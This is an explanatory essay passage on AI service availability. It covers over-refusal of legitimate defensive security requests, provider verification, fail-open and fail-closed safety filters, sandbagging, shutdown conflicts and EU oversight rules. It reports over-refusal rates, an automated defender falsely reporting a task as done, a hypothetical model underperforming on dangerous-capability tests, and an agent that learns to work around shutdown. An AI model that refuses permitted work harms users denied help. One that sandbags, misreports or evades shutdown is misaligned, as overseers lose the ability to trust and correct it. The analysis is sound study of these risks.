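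*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall and 43.8% of those for system hardening, which means making a system harder to attack. Campbell and colleagues call this a "safety-induced denial-of-service" and warn that an automated defender might fail at a step and still report the job as done.

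The models refused 21.8% of requests that stated the student's authorisation, for instance by mentioning the defending team, and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers reworded refused requests to leave out the authorisation, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be chance, because a second attempt with the original wording might also have succeeded. The models are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. The difficulty remains, though, because a model that accepted every claim of authorisation would also help attackers who made the same claim.

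Providers can avoid this guesswork by verifying users outside the conversation. Anthropic runs verification programmes for cyber defenders and life scientists, who then face fewer restrictions. For its Opus models, it also considers "account trust signals". Verification brings back the older arrangement, in which users prove with a credential that they are entitled to access before they make a request. It also excludes people who have a good reason but no credential, such as a student outside any institution.

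If a provider can't verify who is entitled to use a model, everyone may lose access to it. On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, including those still entitled to use them. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on July 1.

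### When the safety filter fails

A filter can crash or become overloaded like any other program. Engineers have to decide in advance whether the service will then continue without it (fail open) or stop (fail closed). A fire door that unlocks in a power cut fails open, and a bank vault that stays locked fails closed.

Failing open keeps the uptime figure high but reduces safety. *From Shield to Target* (2026) warns that attackers can then bypass a filter by exhausting its resources. Failing closed prevents that but lets anyone who can overload the filter shut down the whole service.

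The better choice depends on what the system can do without supervision. If its filter failed, the insurer's assistant could safely keep showing clauses copied from the policy, but it should stop approving payments. A provider of a model that could help design a pathogen has a much stronger reason to stop the service altogether. In either case, the user should be told that part of the service is missing, because a customer who knows the assistant can't process a claim will contact someone who can.

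### Helpfulness, holding back and switching off

Helpfulness is the usual alignment goal closest to availability, but the match is imperfect because the most helpful response is sometimes to withhold an answer. If the policy's wording is ambiguous, the assistant should tell the customer that it can't settle the question and give the number of the claims department. Counting every such reply as downtime would reward guessing. Measuring *r* therefore requires someone to judge which refusals were wrong. Villa and colleagues' predicate φ, which combines availability with the other properties, also requires a judge.

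A model may also deliberately underperform while appearing to serve the user, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose training produced a model that scored below its ability on tests for dangerous capabilities, where a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. Its answers would arrive on time and look like honest attempts. Testers would need to know the model's real ability to notice the shortfall, but they learn about that ability mainly from its answers. The provider, not the model, chose the hidden limit on Fable 5, but the case still shows how hard weakened answers are to spot. The outcry centred on a paragraph in the system card rather than on answers that users had found suspicious.

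Uptime can also conflict with the need to shut a system down. Engineers keep services running by adding backups that take over automatically. Suppose a mistake in the insurer's instructions makes the assistant promise payouts to everyone, and the provider cuts off the model. If the insurer's software switches to a second provider and sends it the same instructions, the promises continue. An agent rewarded for uptime during training could also learn to work around a shutdown as if it were a fault.

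Darapaneni and colleagues explain that the human oversight rules in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act require that people be able to stop, override or ignore a high-risk system. The security definition of availability can accommodate this if the specification treats an authorised stop as correct operation and requires the stop control to work on demand. If a status page recorded the stop as an outage, managers would have a reason to avoid using the control.

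How readily a company uses the control also depends on whether its staff can do the work without the system. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend regular "AI-off" drills in which they do so. An insurer whose staff can still answer questions about coverage can switch the assistant off on the day it starts misdescribing the policy, but an insurer that has let those staff go would leave its customers with nobody to ask.
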